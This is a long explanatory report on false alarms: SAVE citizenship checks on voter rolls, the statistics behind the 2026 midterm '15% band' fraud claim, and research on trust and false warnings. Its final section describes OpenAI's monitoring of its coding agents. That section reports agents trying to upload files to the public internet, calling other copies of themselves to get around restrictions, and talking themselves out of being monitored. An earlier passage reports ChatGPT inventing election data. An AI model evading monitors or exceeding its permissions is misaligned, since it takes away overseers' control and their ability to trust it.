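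Such coincidences are common because even a small group of people forms many pairs. Suppose 1,000 registered voters are called Robert Johnson. They form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, each pair has a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing a birth date. About 23 pairs of different people would then match on both name and birth date. The real number would be higher, because first names go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name tend to be close in age.

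In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated how many matches were real double votes by comparing the number of matching pairs among people recorded as voting in 2012 with the number expected by chance. They concluded that about one voter in 4,000 had cast two ballots. An audit suggested that the true rate could be lower, because small errors in voting records can make an honest voter look like a double voter.

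For some states, the researchers also had Social Security data, which helps to show whether two matching registrations belong to the same person. They used it to test a proposed rule for purging the rolls, under which officials would cancel the older of two matching registrations. The rule would have cancelled about 300 registrations used to cast apparently legitimate votes for each one used to vote twice. Some of those 300 voters might have re-registered in time to vote. If none had, the purge would make sense only if one double vote did more harm than blocking 300 legitimate votes.

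### How SAVE checks citizenship

The main matching system in use today, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), checks for noncitizens. The federal government created it in 1987 to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now runs it. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that election offices rarely used SAVE before 2025 because they had to pay for each search, look up one person at a time and supply an immigration number they seldom had.

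In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. DHS dropped the fees for SAVE, allowed states to upload thousands of names at once and connected the system to Social Security records, so that officials could search with a full Social Security number or just its last four digits. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained a recording in which a DHS official said of the new version, "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks." NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that DHS later added passport records.

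SAVE first checks the citizenship recorded by the Social Security Administration. If that record shows a noncitizen, DHS searches its other databases. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and the record may still list them as noncitizens years later. DHS's own files are more accurate, but SAVE can't search them without an immigration number, which DHS can't always find. SAVE is therefore especially likely to wrongly flag recent citizens who don't yet have a passport as noncitizens. Tens of thousands of people become citizens every month, so more records are constantly becoming outdated.

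Besides immigrants, SAVE could misidentify older Americans and married women who have changed their names, according to a warning from secretaries of state quoted in Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* These officials oversee elections in most states.

Repeating a search will not correct an error caused by an old record, but adding a new source can. In Missouri, SAVE identified one voter as a noncitizen in October 2025 and as a citizen in a later search. When the state asked why, a federal official said DHS had gained access to passport data in the meantime.

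States handled flagged voters differently. Texas sent each county a list and told local officials to investigate, then write to anyone whose citizenship they could not confirm. Missouri told counties to bar flagged voters from voting while the state checked the findings. In Utah, state employees reviewed the names before writing to anyone.

### A low error rate and many wrong flags

By January 2026, states had checked 49.5 million registrations and DHS had referred about 10,000 cases to investigators, or about one for every 5,000 registrations, according to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*. In December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a study of four jurisdictions for which it had detailed data. It found that 22% of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens (News From The States, *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen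 voters*, 2026).

The four jurisdictions may not be typical, but applying their figure to the national total shows how the two kinds of error rate are related:

wrong flags = 22% × 10,000 = 2,200

false-positive rate = 2,200 ÷ 49.49 million citizens ≈ 0.0044%, or about 1 in 22,500

SAVE wrongly flags fewer than one citizen in 20,000, but more than one in five of its flags are wrong, so both its defenders and its critics could cite accurate figures.

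The study's one in five refers to the people SAVE flagged, but Nissenbaum (2026) writes in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that SAVE misidentified "at least one in five American voters as noncitizens". At that rate, SAVE would have flagged nearly ten million of the 49.5 million registrations.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of registered voters who are noncitizens. Utah checked more than 2 million voter records in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely noncitizens, or about one in 38,000. If SAVE flagged all 52 and wrongly flagged 1 in 22,500 of the citizens on Utah's rolls, about 89 flags would be wrong, or 63% of the total. In the national illustration, only 22% were wrong at the same false-positive rate, because noncitizens make up a smaller share of Utah's rolls.

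The risk of a wrong flag also varies between citizens, which an average false-positive rate doesn't show. It is almost zero for most citizens but can be substantial for those who resemble the people SAVE is meant to find. Missouri at first searched only for about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to suspect. The resulting list for St. Louis County had 691 names. After DHS supplied better data and the state revised its lists, officials had withdrawn 558 of these flags (81%), leaving 133. If everyone on the county's list came from the group of 6,000, the county's withdrawn flags amount to about 9% of that group, roughly 2,000 times the average rate calculated above.

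In Texas, a single error rate has been hard to establish. In October 2025 the secretary of state, Jane Nelson, announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens among more than 18 million registered voters. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from 97 counties that had tried to verify their lists, and found that more than 5% of the people flagged were confirmed citizens. This is a minimum because it leaves out citizens who had not yet answered a letter or whose papers nobody had found.

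Denton County, north of Dallas, had 84 people on its list. Twelve proved that they were citizens. Fourteen had said on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. The county could not determine whether the other 58 were citizens. The share of wrong flags was therefore between 14%, if none of those 58 were citizens, and 83%, if all of them were. Among the 26 settled cases, it was 46%. The county's elections administrator, Frank Phillips, suspected that most of the people on the list were citizens.

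ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of the 97 people flagged in Travis County, which includes Austin, had already shown proof of citizenship to the state agency that issues driving licences. The Washington Times (2026) later put the number at 65. The two figures imply error rates of 11% and 67%, though further checking may explain the increase. Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that Nelson's office acknowledged substantial errors when it announced the results of the statewide effort in September 2026.

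### Announced totals and checked totals

Officials have often publicised the number of flagged voters before anyone has checked the flags. The Trump administration said in 2026 that it had found 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of four states. DHS later indicated to states that the data were preliminary (Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026, *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*).

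The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) lists 2,549 "noncitizen registrants" on the state's rolls. Groves (2026) reports in *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of these people had applied to register but were still in "pending" status, so they had never been registered voters. Many may well have been noncitizens, in which case SAVE was right about their citizenship but the report was wrong to describe them as registered. In Nevada, the citizenship data were wrong. State officials examined 185 voters whom DHS had identified as noncitizens and found that all of them were citizens, according to Rivas in *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada*.

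In 2012, Florida officials compared the state's voter roll with driving licence records and produced a list of about 180,000 potential noncitizens. A licence record can show that someone was a noncitizen when they applied, but not that they have since become a citizen. After checking the list, officials were left with 85 names, about one in 2,100 of the original total.

| Place and year | Names at first | After checking |
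|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2012 | 180,000 | 85 |
| Georgia, 2026 | 2,549 | Most had never been registered |
| Nevada, 2026 | 185 | No noncitizens |
| St. Louis County, Missouri, 2025–26 | 691 | 133 still flagged |
| Boone County, Missouri, 2025–26 | 74 | 33 still flagged |

Missouri had not finished reviewing the remaining names, so they were not confirmed noncitizens either. The Center for Election Innovation & Research, which tracks such claims, found that the number fell drastically in every case that officials properly investigated. It also observed that the revised numbers usually get far less public attention. An inflated first announcement is therefore harmful even if somebody corrects it a month later. Singh (2026) warns in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* that misuse of the system can erode trust in elections.

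A citizenship check does not show whether a registered voter has voted. SAVE identified 403 potential noncitizens among Louisiana's 2.96 million registered voters, and 83 of them had voted at least once since the 1980s. It was unclear how many of the 83 were actually noncitizens. Louisiana's secretary of state, Nancy Landry, said that illegal registration and voting by noncitizens was not a systemic problem there. *The hunt for noncitizen voters in Georgia yields few results* (Groves, 2026) reports that reviews in Georgia have also found noncitizen voters to be rare.

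Even the unchecked numbers put a rough limit on the size of the problem. Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, said he believed that "at least tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands" of noncitizens were illegally registered nationwide. If DHS referred cases at the same rate across all 174 million registered voters, it would refer about 35,000. Removing 22% as wrongly flagged would leave about 27,000, which is consistent with Lee's lower figure but not his higher one. The estimate is crude, since states that have refused to take part may have more noncitizens or keep better records, and SAVE may miss some noncitizens.

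### The case for using SAVE

SAVE does find noncitizens on the rolls. *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens* (Lucas, 2026) reports that at least seven states identified some in the first half of 2026. When people register, states typically require only a declaration of citizenship under penalty of perjury, not proof. This safeguard can fail even when the applicant tells the truth, as it did with the fourteen people in Denton County. Without a check against outside records, a mistake like that can remain on the rolls for years.

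Finding such mistakes can also help immigrants, since a noncitizen who votes can face prison and deportation. The Public Interest Legal Foundation (2025), a conservative group that supports stricter maintenance of voter rolls, told DHS that some immigrants don't know they are registered. It cited South Dakota, where a fault at the driver licensing agency had automatically registered noncitizens and SAVE helped officials correct the problem.

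Defenders also argue that a flag is only a reason to check someone's citizenship. Brian Broderick, who leads the DHS division that oversees SAVE, admitted that SAVE can't always find the latest information on people born abroad. But he said that when it can't confirm someone's citizenship, the state decides what to do. The Bipartisan Policy Center similarly found that SAVE performs poorly when officials rely on it alone to determine citizenship, but is valuable as an initial screen.

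Utah's experience supports this. In a review that began in 2025, the state first compared its voter roll with driving licence data, which left 71,314 people whose status was unclear. A SAVE search reduced that to 8,836, sparing officials from checking more than 62,000 people by hand. Staff then reviewed the remaining records and cut the list to 486. In January 2026, the state announced that it had confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. SAVE was very useful for clearing people, but the 8,836 names would have been almost entirely wrong as a list of noncitizens, even judged by the later audit, which found 52 confirmed or likely noncitizens.

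Deidre Henderson, the Republican lieutenant governor who oversees Utah's elections, still called SAVE "notoriously inaccurate". Richer (2026) is more favourable in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*. He expects the program to have little effect on how elections are run and perhaps to improve the rolls slightly. These judgements are compatible if states check the flags before acting on them.

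A flag may be more than a prompt, however. Broderick told a conference that when SAVE flags voters as noncitizens, it also refers them to DHS for possible criminal investigation. A state can ignore a flag when it maintains its voter roll, but investigators may already have the person's name by then.

### When a flag becomes a penalty

In Texas, flagged voters who received a letter had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration, according to Biometric Update's *Rapid expansion of DHS's citizenship database raises new election concerns*. A wrong flag at first causes the voter some worry and a search for papers, but once the deadline passes, a citizen can lose the right to vote until officials restore the registration, even though no one has shown that the flag was right.

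The letter has a deadline because noncitizens could otherwise stay on the rolls by ignoring it. But failing to answer is weak evidence that someone is a noncitizen. The letter may go to an old address, or the voter may mistake it for a scam, be away, or struggle to find a naturalisation certificate from decades ago.

Utah wrote to the 486 people whose citizenship it could not immediately verify and received 52 replies, many of them from older voters who had registered before the state required a driving licence or Social Security number. A rule that removed everyone who did not reply would have removed 434 people, although the state had confirmed only one noncitizen.

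Texas let each county decide how to investigate, and counties treated similar people differently. Denton County removed everyone who missed the deadline. Some other counties sent letters but kept people who did not respond, and some waited for clearer instructions. Sofia Minotti, a Denton County voter born in Argentina, had become a citizen years earlier and could prove it, but said she felt unfairly singled out. Another voter, Nel, lost his registration in December 2025 because SAVE relied on outdated data, according to a court complaint described in WIRED's *DHS's Data Grab Is Getting Citizens Kicked Off Voter Rolls*.

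Officials could easily have avoided some of these letters by checking with the Texas Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a driving licence. When Potter County asked the department about nine flagged voters, it quickly confirmed that three had proof on file. Nelson's office neither ran this check on the statewide list nor told counties to do so. Her spokesperson said that the office was not an investigative agency. Citizens therefore had to produce documents that another state agency already had.

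Missouri told counties to suspend flagged voters even earlier, before verifying the findings. When asked whether that was a problem, Secretary of State Denny Hoskins said it was a "good point". St. Louis election officials left flagged voters' eligibility unchanged on their attorney's advice. The Boone County clerk, Brianna Lennon, found that one of her staff had helped the second person on the list register to vote at his naturalization ceremony. About 70 Missouri clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House to object to the lists.

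These errors also made the officials who were supposed to use SAVE trust it less. Lennon said she would welcome accurate data on noncitizens but would not remove anyone solely because of a SAVE flag. Celia Israel, the voter registrar in Travis County, asked why she would rely on a system that had proved inaccurate. Their caution protects citizens, but if officials start ignoring SAVE altogether, they will also miss the noncitizens it correctly identifies.

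### The court rulings of 2026

On 22 June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the expanded version of SAVE. She ruled that Congress had prohibited the government from centralising Americans' personal data in this way, and said that the system threatened the right to vote (Swenson and Hussein 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). DHS's general counsel, James Percival, replied that the left was fighting to stop the government "from solving problems they insist do not exist".

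In early September an appeals court refused to restore the system immediately (Rivas, 2026, *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*). On 25 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, the Supreme Court sided 6–3 with the administration and temporarily allowed states to use the expanded system (CBS News, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*). News From The States (2026) reports in *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* that election experts expected the decision to have little immediate effect, and that the search for noncitizens had not led to purges large enough to matter in November.

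The Supreme Court's order did not protect a separate Justice Department programme, which a federal judge struck down in October. Under the programme, the department collected states' full voter rolls, compared them with federal records and pressed states to remove people. *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the ruling also stopped the department from using rolls that states had handed over voluntarily for the programme.

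By election day, 3 November, another federal judge had ordered the administration to stop creating and distributing lists of alleged noncitizen voters in certain states. The judge found that the lists probably violated federal privacy and rulemaking laws, according to *In victory for voters, judge orders Trump administration to stop challenging votes* (Knutson, 2026).

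## The 2026 midterm formula and what fraud claims do to trust

The fraud claims that President Trump shared after the midterm elections of November 2026 named nobody, so officials could not check them person by person, as they could the lists of alleged noncitizens. According to the most elaborate claim, the "15% band", the Republicans' losses were so even that the count was suspect. Half of the formula behind it follows from the other half by simple algebra, and the rest roughly describes a national swing against a party. It is harder to tell how such claims affect public trust, because the people most receptive to them have usually just lost an election.

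### The claim Trump shared

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with about 255 of the 435 House seats according to Crosscheck's *Trump's 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026). Trump said on election night that he would accept the results. Three days later an X account called "Truth is Freedom" posted a chart of 59 races for senator and governor, with two formulas:

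Republican share in 2026 = 0.85 × Trump's share in 2024

Democratic share in 2026 = Harris's share in 2024 + 0.15 × Trump's share in 2024

Lead Stories' *NO Uniform '15% Band' Formula Mapping Trump's 2024 Result* (2026) reproduces the full text of the post. The post's author wrote that the formula explained 88% of the variation between races, that the multiplier hardly changed when any one state was left out, and that Republican and Democratic states had shifted by the same 15%. The author argued that such an even pattern called for hand counts and checks of who had voted, but did not explain how anybody could have produced it by cheating.

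Trump reposted the claim on 7 November, according to *Trump promotes posts questioning midterm results* (Mock, 2026). *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results* (Schneid, 2026) reports that two days later he asked in his own post whether anybody really believed the election was honest, and blamed "the machines" without explaining what he meant.

### Why the second formula is not a second finding

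Suppose that only two parties stand. Let T be Trump's share in a state in 2024 and H be Harris's, so that T + H = 1. If the Republican share in 2026 is kT for some number k, the Democrats get everything else:

Democratic share = 1 − kT = (T + H) − kT = H + (1 − k)T

With k = 0.85, this is the post's second formula. The algebra works for any k, so anyone who accepts the first formula has already accepted the second. It is only approximate for real results, because minor parties took about 2% of the vote in 2024, but the error is small in most states.

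The author also presented it as strange that the Democrats' gain depended on Trump's earlier share (T) and not on Harris's (H). With two parties, T = 1 − H, so a gain of 0.15T can equally be written in terms of Harris's share, as 0.15 − 0.15H.

A party's share can fall without any voter changing sides, so the formulas also don't show that 15% of Trump's voters switched. The post described 150 out of every 1,000 "Trump points" landing on the Democratic side. The headline of *President Trump Amplifies Explosive "15% Band" Analysis* (Hoft, 2026) changed these points to votes and attributed the "algorithmic" pattern to the Democrats. Suppose Trump had 600 votes in a state and Harris had 400. If all 400 Harris voters come back for the midterm but only 416 of the Trump voters do, the Republican share drops from 60% to 51%, as the formula predicts, and the Democratic share rises from 40% to 49%.

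The national totals suggest that something like this happened. Another graphic that Trump shared projected 55.6 million votes for Republican House candidates and 70.4 million for Democrats. In 2024 Trump had received about 77.3 million votes and Harris about 75.0 million. Both parties lost votes, but the Republicans lost far more. Their share of the two-party vote fell from 50.8% to 44.1%, which is 87% of Trump's share. A multiplier close to 0.85 therefore reflects the size of the national defeat. The totals can't show how much of that defeat came from Republicans staying at home and how much from voters switching.

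### Why the losses were so even

American midterms are largely a judgement on the president, and voters in states as different as Wyoming and Massachusetts are judging the same one. The simplest model of such an election is a uniform swing, in which a party loses the same number of percentage points everywhere. The table compares the post's formula with a uniform swing of eight points.

| Trump's share in 2024 | 0.85 × that share | Eight-point swing |
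|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34.0% | 32% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 42% |
| 60% | 51.0% | 52% |
| 70% | 59.5% | 62% |

The two predictions never differ by more than 2.5 points, so a chart of an ordinary uniform swing would also show a fairly even band. The author claimed that the multiplier fitted the results better than two standard swing models, which may well be true. A better fit would not be suspicious either, because a party has more voters to lose where it had more to begin with. If 15% of Trump's voters in every state had deserted his party and nobody else had changed their vote, the Republican share would have been exactly 0.85 times his.

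The formula also fit less closely than the post suggested. Most states lean the same way from one election to the next, so explaining 88% of the variation is unremarkable. If Trump's shares had a standard deviation of ten points across the 59 races, the formula would typically miss by about three points, and many elections are decided by less than that.

The stability of the multiplier proves even less, because an average of 59 numbers hardly moves when one is left out, however scattered they are. Suppose the multiplier is a plain average of 59 ratios, equal to 0.85, and one Republican received 1.05 times Trump's share. That race breaks the pattern completely, but leaving it out lowers the average only to 0.847, which is within the range of 0.846 to 0.853 that the post gave as evidence of uniformity.

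Maarten Schenk of Lead Stories made the scatter visible by redrawing the chart. The original was very wide, which squeezed the lines together, and it mixed both parties and both kinds of office. Schenk plotted only the Republican Senate candidates' results against 85% of Trump's share, used a narrower chart, and added three missing states: Alaska, Arkansas and Montana. Several heavily Republican states, including West Virginia, Oklahoma, Alabama and Kentucky, came within about a point of the formula. The Republican in Wyoming did better than predicted. The misses grew larger in both directions towards the Democratic end of the chart, and in Maine the Republican candidate did better than Trump had in 2024.

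Some states were still counting at the time. Lead Stories was also partly answering a stronger claim than the post had made, since the post's author wrote "almost everywhere" and gave a figure below 100%. The new chart refutes anyone who read the post as describing an exact rule, but it would not persuade someone who merely found the average pattern odd. The arithmetic of swing is a better answer for that person. Mock objects that the post excluded some races that did not fit. The objection is fair, though Arkansas, one of the states Lead Stories restored, fitted well.

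### Twenty million votes

Two more of the posts Trump shared were about vote totals. One compared the 51.3 million votes for Democratic House candidates in 2022 with the 70.4 million projected for 2026 and concluded that the party had "materialized 20 million new votes". Sellers (2026) answers in *Here We Go Again* that Democratic House candidates gained nearly 25 million votes between the 2014 and 2018 midterms, going from 35.4 million to 60.3 million.

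The other concerned the race for governor of Texas, where Greg Abbott, the Republican incumbent, slightly increased his vote to 4.52 million and still lost. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, received about 5.23 million, almost 1.7 million more than the Democrat received four years earlier. Sellers points out that turnout rose by about 1.8 million. That makes the figures consistent with each other, but it doesn't rule out fraud, because ballot stuffing also raises turnout, as it did in Russia. The stronger evidence against fraud is that 7.7 million Texans had visibly voted before election day and that even strongly Republican counties moved towards the Democrats. Crosscheck reports that neither courts nor auditors found irregularities in the midterms. A later section explains how ballot audits can settle such questions.

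### Claims from 2020 and 2024

The argument from the 15% band was that the change since the last election was too regular. Charles Cicchetti's one-in-a-quadrillion figure from 2020, discussed in the first section, rested on the opposite complaint, that Biden's support differed too much from Hillary Clinton's four years earlier. If analysts can treat both change and regularity as signs of fraud, they can find such signs in any election.

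Cicchetti's number is so extreme because the electorate is large and his method treats each ballot as an independent random draw. With as many voters as Arizona had in 2016 and 2020, a change of about a third of a percentage point in a party's share would be enough to produce odds of one in a quadrillion. Parties' shares nearly always change by more than that in four years.

Cicchetti also tested whether Georgia's early-counted and late-counted ballots could be random samples from the same population. They could not, as anyone who knew how Georgia counts ballots would have expected, because counties and voting methods differ both in their politics and in how quickly their ballots are counted. The assumption that early and late ballots should look alike also misled observers in Bolivia.

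In their 2021 review, Eggers, Garro and Grimmer found flaws in both tests and in the argument about bellwether counties. They also examined work by the economist John Lott, who compared precincts on either side of county borders and reported suspicious absentee votes in Fulton County, Georgia. This design was more sensible than Cicchetti's, since neighbouring precincts often have similar voters. But the result depended on which county's figures Lott subtracted from the other's, and that choice was arbitrary. When Eggers and colleagues used a method that did not depend on the order of subtraction, the evidence of fraud disappeared.

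Some claims from 2020 are harder to disprove. A report for the Trump campaign alleged that 10,651 Georgians had voted in the state after filing a change of address. In a 2024 brief, researchers at the Hoover Institution explain that students, soldiers and people with second homes also forward their mail, and that it is extremely difficult to tell which of them are still legally residents. The researchers could not rule out that a meaningful number of nonresidents had voted, but they could say that the address records were not evidence of it.

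After Kamala Harris lost in 2024, the accusations came from the other side. The Election Truth Alliance, the group that used Mebane's estimate for Pennsylvania in a lawsuit, also published charts of early voting in Clark County, Nevada. Candidates' shares varied widely among machines that had counted few ballots and bunched together, with Trump ahead, at busier ones. The group took this as a sign of possible manipulation, but chance alone would make the shares bunch together as machines count more ballots. In an evenly split electorate, a candidate's share among 50 random ballots typically differs from the candidate's overall share by about seven points, and among 1,000 ballots by only 1.6. Chance would not explain why Trump did better at busy machines, but the busiest polling places may attract different voters from the quiet ones.

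AI has made such analyses easier to produce. The Hoover researchers describe how the election board of Washoe County, also in Nevada, refused to certify a primary because of a statistical analysis by ChatGPT that purported to show fraud. ChatGPT had invented the election data, and the board later certified the result.

### Experiments on fraud claims and corrections

A false alarm about an election can reduce people's trust in the election, their trust in whoever raised the alarm, and their willingness to listen to the next alarm. These losses need not occur together, since a voter may lose faith in the count and still admire the politician who attacked it.

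Most experiments measure trust in the election. Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues ran one of the best known after the 2018 midterms and reported it in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*. In a national survey, they showed some participants tweets in which politicians alleged fraud without evidence, and also gave some of these participants fact-checks from mainstream sources. Reading the allegations lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, but did not reduce support for democracy itself. The fact-checks did not measurably restore confidence.

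That last result is discouraging for anyone who relies on charts like the one from Lead Stories, but it concerns one kind of correction. *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports more success in experiments in the United States and Brazil. Confidence rose when the researchers told people in advance how officials keep elections secure, and when reassurance came from especially credible sources, such as people speaking against their own political interest. A correction's effect may therefore depend less on its content than on who delivers it and when. Kim Geun-sik, the South Korean conservative who lost narrowly and called the fraud claims nonsense, was better placed than an election commission to persuade other conservatives.

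Both of these studies concern allegations that lack evidence, whereas *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026) examines what happens when a respected body criticizes an election and the government disputes the criticism. The paper reports two experiments about a hypothetical disputed election in Kenya, one with about 1,000 Kenyan citizens and the other with about 200 current and former American foreign policy officials. Participants read a critical report by international observers. Some then read a government rebuttal that either attacked the observers' credibility or cited praise from a "zombie" monitor, an observer group that approves elections whatever their quality.

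The critical report substantially lowered both groups' opinion of the election. Neither rebuttal swayed the Kenyans, but both partly restored the election's reputation among the American officials. Overall, the rebuttals also made the officials less inclined to punish the government, for example by suspending aid. However, attacking the observers provoked a backlash in the policies the officials recommended, while citing the friendly monitor did not. The professionals were easier to sway than the public, possibly because the Kenyans knew their country's politics at first hand and the officials had to rely on other people's reports.

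These experiments help explain why the OAS's statement was so influential in Bolivia, a case Özkaraca and Pratt cite. A credible observer's criticism is powerful, and a government can't easily persuade its own citizens to dismiss it, even if the observer is mistaken. But Özkaraca and Pratt varied the government's answer, not whether the criticism was true, so their results provide little evidence about how much trust an observer loses when an alarm turns out to be wrong.

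Gerardo de Icaza, who directs the OAS department responsible for election observation, wrote that fraud allegations become self-reinforcing once part of the electorate believes them. *The Election Fraud Epidemic* (de Icaza, 2026) reserves the word "fraud" for irregularities that are deliberate, widespread and large enough to distort the result, and distinguishes it from administrative error and unfair rules. The essay applies this standard to Honduras, where the OAS judged the 2025 election deeply flawed but not fraudulent. It discusses false or unsupported claims in five countries, but not Bolivia, where the OAS itself made the disputed claim.

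### Confidence after the midterms

Surveys taken after the 2026 midterms found broad satisfaction with how the elections were run, but a wide gap between the parties. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) presents a Pew Research Center survey of 10,247 adults, including 7,692 who said they had voted. Pew conducted the survey between 9 and 15 November, just after Trump shared the posts. The figures by party come from *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026).

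| Share of voters who thought that | Voted for a Democrat | Voted for a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Officials ran the elections well nationwide | 97% | 63% |
| The count of polling-place ballots was accurate | 97% | 76% |
| The count of mail ballots was accurate | 94% | 44% |
| The count of their own ballot was accurate | 98% | 81% |

Almost twice as many Republican voters trusted the count of their own ballots as trusted the nationwide count of mail ballots. They knew about the nationwide count mostly from what they had heard rather than from direct experience, so years of fraud claims would be expected to damage trust in it most. The new claims made no visible difference, however. After the 2022 midterms, 41% of Republican voters were confident in the mail count, slightly fewer than in 2026.

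Supporters of a losing party nearly always trust the result less, so a gap in trust between the parties is weak evidence that fraud claims caused it. The size of the change in a party's trust from one election to the next is more informative. According to NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026), researchers at the University of California San Diego found that 52% of Republicans trusted the vote count in 2026, compared with more than 80% after Trump's victory in 2024. Thad Kousser, who co-directs the university's election centre, thought a swing of about ten points would be closer to ideal. After the 2020 election, when Trump spent months claiming to have won, a similar survey found that only 22% of Republicans trusted the count.

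*After the Midterms, More Americans Are Confident in Our Elections*, from the advocacy group States United Democracy Center, came closer to isolating the effect of the result because it surveyed the same 1,222 people just before and just after the midterms. The share of Democrats who were confident that elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%, while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. Much of the Republican decline since 2024 may therefore have happened before the results were known, although the two surveys asked different questions. Even this design can't separate the effect of defeat from that of fraud claims, since Republicans experienced both between the two interviews.

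Democrats had been worried as well. Associated Press' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reports that 55% of Democratic voters were confident in October that the midterm count would be accurate, down from 75% in 2022. Many feared that Trump would interfere, but NPR reports that the federal interference they feared at polling places did not happen. Winning then restored much of the Democrats' confidence within weeks, so a loss of trust need not be permanent. Republicans did not share in the recovery, which makes it harder to attribute to a well-run election.

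Few Republican politicians joined Trump in questioning the results. Klawans (2026), in *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims*, cites an AFP report that fraud claims had "slowed to a trickle" and a Trump adviser's explanation that the Democratic victory was "too big to rig". David Becker of the Center for Election Innovation & Research doubted that the margin mattered much to people who profit from conspiracy theories. Trump's posts questioning the results, which began four days before the article appeared, also count against its headline. Still, losing candidates in prominent races conceded, and they had good reason to do so whether or not it affected public opinion.

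Their restraint did not win over Republican voters, at least not within two weeks, but it may have kept trust from being even lower. Republican trust was 30 points higher than in 2020, when the party's leaders fought the result, but the two elections differed in too many other ways to show that restraint caused the gap.

### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, is the tendency to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. Researchers have studied it much more thoroughly for tornado warnings and machine alarms than for elections, and they disagree about how strong it is.

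Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the record of false warnings in the areas they struck. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people than expected and injured between 14% and 32% more. The study did not observe how people responded to warnings, so the explanation that they ignored them is an inference.

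Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and reached a different conclusion. People had little idea how often warnings in their own county had been false, and the true rate did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would act. One way to reconcile the two studies is that people may not act in a tornado as they told a survey they would.

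In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. Participants trusted and followed the advice less when it gave many false alarms. Modestly reducing false alarms made little difference, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved decisions.

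The evidence on equipment is mixed too. Axelsson, as the first section noted, thought that operators soon stop trusting a device that often gives false alarms. But *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, examined 495 automatic collision warnings to American air traffic controllers and found no such effect. Almost half of the warnings were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings responded to fewer warnings overall, but the study found no sign that they were ignoring the true ones or reacting more slowly. They could see the aircraft on their own screens and had often begun to act before the warning sounded.

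The controllers had an advantage because they could check alarms themselves, quickly and with little effort. Missouri's election clerks could do some of this with SAVE. Brianna Lennon refused to remove voters on the basis of a flag alone. This was a healthy distrust, since it meant giving the next flag less weight without ignoring it.

Ordinary voters are in a worse position than either group. People know by evening if a tornado warning was false, but a supporter of the losing party may never accept that a fraud alarm was false, and then has no reason to discount the next one. People who rejected the first claim may discount every later one from the same source, including a true one. Repeated false alarms could make one part of the public too quick to believe in fraud and another too slow, though nobody appears to have tested this directly. Among Republicans in the San Diego survey, only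 15% thought that politicians talked about voter fraud too much.

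## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

When an AI agent sets off an alarm, staff at the company running it can open the full record of the session. Everyone else, like voters, has to rely on what is published. OpenAI has described the monitoring of its own agents several times since March 2026. Its figures show that serious alerts were rare, but they are much weaker evidence that serious misconduct was rare.

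### What the monitor read in March

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful language models at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done in a session, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The chain of thought may show why an agent deleted a file, which the action alone does not.

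People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that only alerts at OpenAI's highest severity level, P0, page the security team immediately. The monitor had caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other versions of themselves to get around restrictions. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

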